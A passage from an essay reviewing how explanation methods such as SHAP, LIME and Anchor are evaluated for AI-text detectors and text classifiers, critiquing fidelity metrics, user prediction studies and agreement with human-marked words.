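| New ending above shared beginning | 0.774 | 0.587 | 0.289 | 0.498 |

Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that SHAP is the most faithful and stable of the three. The evidence for stability is good, but the evidence for fidelity comes almost entirely from the pointing game. In the removal test, which used only documents the detectors had labelled correctly, masking random words lowered accuracy as much as masking SHAP's top ten. The researchers also noticed that inserting random words made texts look more human-written to the detectors. If masking has the same effect, it could turn nearly every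 "machine" verdict into "human", and accuracy would fall by about half whichever words were masked.

LIME's stability figures are also odd, because its explanations agreed more after an edit to the text (0.394) than after a second run on the same text (0.136). Explaining an edited text requires a new run too, so agreement should be no higher after an edit. The two figures probably come from different calculations.

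### Predicting what the detector will say

The user study ran in March and April 2024 with 36 students with a background in computer science. Each student worked with one detector and one explanation method. They first saw the detector's verdicts on 18 documents and predicted its verdicts on 18 others. They then studied explanations for the first 18 and predicted the verdicts on the second 18 again. The researchers had paired documents with similar explanations, so that studying the explanation for one could help students predict the verdict on the other.

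Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it showed why the detector reached its verdict, showed how the detector works, and would help them predict. The published accuracies are consistent with 216 predictions per method, or twelve people with 18 documents each.

| | SHAP | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 75.5% | 74.1% | 69.4% |
| Accuracy after explanations | 77.8% | 64.4% | 69.9% |
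| Change in correct predictions, out of 216 | +5 | −21 | +1 |
| Rating for "why" | 3.06 | 3.60 | 2.57 |
| Rating for "how" | 2.86 | 3.37 | 2.48 |
| Rating for "will help me predict" | 2.84 | 3.31 | 2.51 |

LIME received the highest ratings but was the only method that made people less accurate. Their accuracy fell by 9.7 percentage points, a statistically significant drop (the paper's figure of 13.12% is relative to the starting accuracy). The significance test treated all 216 predictions as independent although they came from twelve people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. But accuracy fell by 7 to 11 points with each of the three detectors, which were tested with different participants and documents. The small gains for SHAP and Anchor were not significant.

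The ratings are harder to compare, because nobody saw more than one method. LIME also showed only its top ten words, while SHAP coloured the whole text. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that this difference in length may partly explain why LIME seemed more useful.

SHAP came first in both the automated scores and the users' results, and LIME, whose top word did no better than a random one in the pointing game, misled people. The pointing game and the consistency test ranked all three methods in the same order as the users' results. But two rankings of three methods have a one in six chance of matching by luck, and the other three tests put Anchor last. SHAP's clear lead in stability also came with only five more correct predictions.

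Even those five may not show that anyone understood the detector better. Suppose a detector is right on 95% of documents, and a participant who knows nothing about it can recognise machine-written text 75% of the time. By answering what they believe is true, the participant matches the detector on

$$0.95 \times 0.75 + 0.05 \times 0.25 = 72.5\%$$

of documents. If practice raises their own skill to 85%, the match rises to 81.5%, although they have learned nothing about the detector. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of explanations from growing familiarity with the two kinds of text. A group that studied the documents a second time without explanations would have helped. So would choosing documents so that the detector is wrong on half of them. The participant would then match it 50% of the time at either level of skill, and any improvement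 would have to come from learning about the detector.

### Later tests of the same link

Explanation methods differ in many ways besides fidelity, so a cleaner experiment changes fidelity alone. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, did this with 200 people. They built explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct by a known standard, for a classifier of artificial time series where prior knowledge didn't help. Some of the differences in correctness did not affect how well people understood the classifier. The task was very different from reading news, but the result suggests that fidelity scores can improve without improving users' understanding.

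Hong and Roth (2026) later applied the prediction test to written explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They gave 28 people yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers, and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. When participants also saw GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth count this as evidence that explanations help, but a gain this small could be due to chance. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

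Hong and Roth also used language models as stand-ins for people. On average, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by 15, far more than the 2 points for people. The models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports significant gains in prediction from the explanations of every model tested, though some models' explanations made prediction worse on one dataset.

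A language model standing in for a human reader can score well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the output of text classifiers on samples where the classifier was wrong half the time, so always giving the correct category would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, a model given only the task and the category names scored above 70%, and adding explanations changed little. In a task on medical professions, two explanation methods both scored 0.712, although one described the category "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" and the other used "scholarship" and "professor".

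Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" stops the model from doing the classification itself, but creates another shortcut. An explanation that revealed only which name belonged to which label beat all the other concept-based methods, though it contained no information about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including this empty explanation as a baseline and oversampling the classifier's errors.

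Asking people to rate explanations is no substitute for testing usefulness either. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that almost any explanation raises satisfaction compared with none, whatever its quality. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found no positive association between standard automated criteria and how clear analysts found an explanation or how confident they felt. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) studied explanations that show how an input would have to change to get a different result. It found only weak links between automated scores and people's ratings, and combining several scores did not reliably help. These two studies show that automated scores predict opinions poorly, but the opinions themselves could overrate or underrate an explanation. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility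 of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), some explanations helped people predict a text classifier's output but left them less confident, while LIME had the opposite effect.

### Agreement with words that people marked

Another common shortcut is to ask people once which words justify the correct category, then score every explanation against their marks. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, included this as one of five properties. They measured it with average precision. If $H$ is the set of marked words and $T_k$ the explanation's top $k$ words, then

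$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\,:\,\text{word } k \,\in\, H} \frac{|H \cap T_k|}{k}$$

Suppose a classifier labels the headline "Daily Buzz reveals shocking miracle cure" false only because it has learned to associate "Buzz", part of the outlet's name, with false stories. People have marked "shocking" and "miracle". An explanation that ranks those two words first scores (1/1 + 2/2)/2 = 1. A faithful explanation ranks "Buzz" first. If the other words follow in headline order, the marked words come fourth and fifth, and the explanation scores (1/4 + 2/5)/2 = 0.325. An evaluator who chose by this score would pick the explanation that doesn't reveal the classifier's bias against the outlet.

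The score measures plausibility because the marks record how people would justify the category, independently of the classifier. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) lists three possible reasons for a mismatch: a poor explanation, an inaccurate model, or a model that reasons differently from people. Ratings can have the same problem, as when Stradiotti and colleagues asked football fans how closely an explanation of a predicted scoring chance matched the one they would give.

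Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, used a similar comparison to evaluate models instead of explanations. They assumed that integrated gradients are faithful and correlated the method's scores with the words in people's explanations. The smaller version of BERT was 48% accurate and had the highest agreement, 0.21 above a baseline that used explanations written for other examples. The large version of ELECTRA, another transformer, was 58% accurate but had an agreement of only 0.07. Agreement can test the model if the explanation is known to be faithful, or the explanation if the model is known to reason as people do, but it can't test both at once.

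Atanasova and colleagues expected explanations with high agreement to be easier to understand, but warned that agreement doesn't show that the scores explain the prediction. In their experiments with three datasets and three kinds of network, high fidelity and high agreement did not necessarily occur together. They also computed agreement for the correct category even when the classifier had chosen another, so the agreement score gives little information about explanations of errors.

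Their other properties were fidelity, two kinds of consistency, and whether the importance scores reveal the classifier's confidence. The consistency measures check whether explanations are similar when the network's internal activations are similar, which is a better test than checking whether the predicted category stays the same. Gradient methods had the best average over all five properties. But on film reviews classified by BERT, random scores averaged 0.517, higher than a Shapley method (0.481) and occlusion (0.323), so the average is a poor guide to quality. The average also hides a difference that matters to users, which is that LIME, occlusion and the Shapley method were the best at revealing the classifier's confidence, although they did worse on most other properties.

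### Predicting a classifier and judging a claim

The detector study defined usefulness as how much an explanation helps people predict a model's output. Developers need such predictions to find faults, and editors need them to decide which of a tool's warnings to trust. Suppose a detector has learned that texts opening with "Hi!" come from people. Schoenegger and colleagues mention such greetings as an example of first words that can strongly influence a detector. A faithful explanation would highlight "Hi!", so an editor could predict that a machine-written text will pass as human if someone adds a greeting, and could confirm this with one test. A developer could remove greetings from the training data. If the explanation highlighted a stiff phrase instead, both would look for the fault in the wrong place, even if the highlight seemed sensible.

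Fidelity is necessary here but may not be enough. An importance score describes one text, and the user has to work out a rule that holds for others. This is easy when the classifier relies on a greeting, but hard when it relies on slight differences in the frequency of many words, as detectors may do.

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, instead tested whether explanations helped people do the classifier's own task. They asked 42 people to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, with and without explanations, and counted an explanation as useful if it saved time. Anchor's rules did best on this measure, but people rated their satisfaction with them at only 2.62 out of 5. When 39 people chose the explanation they trusted most, 27 picked words from a logistic regression trained to imitate the classifier, and one picked Anchor.

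The automated scores did not predict this pattern. LIME's importance scores had a correlation of 0.92 with changes in the classifier's output, yet LIME got the lowest satisfaction rating, 2.55. Anchor's rules were right only 65% of the time. The 0.92 and the 65% come from different measures, so they don't show which method has higher fidelity. Time is also a weak measure of usefulness, because people can answer quickly by copying a hint without reading the review, and the study doesn't report whether their answers were correct.

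LIME's fidelity and stability scores may depend heavily on the choice of classifier. The classifier was a linear model that adds up contributions from words, which is also the kind of model LIME fits. LIME gave the same explanation for this model on every run, but its explanations for the detectors had little in common from one run to the next.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help a fact-checker establish whether a claim is true. Suppose a classifier flags "The city closed 14 libraries last year" as false because "closed" and "last year" were common in the false claims it was trained on. A faithful explanation highlights those words. It would help an editor predict that the classifier will also flag "The city closed two schools last year", and perhaps decide to ignore such warnings, but it wouldn't help the editor find out how many libraries closed. The council's list of branches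 would settle that, whether or not the classifier had been given it. In the trials on claims, too, selected evidence was a safer form of help than an argument for the system's verdict.

*Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (2022) recommends evaluating explanations on the task they are meant to support. For the library claim, this means asking people how many libraries closed, and for the classifier, asking them which claim it will flag next.
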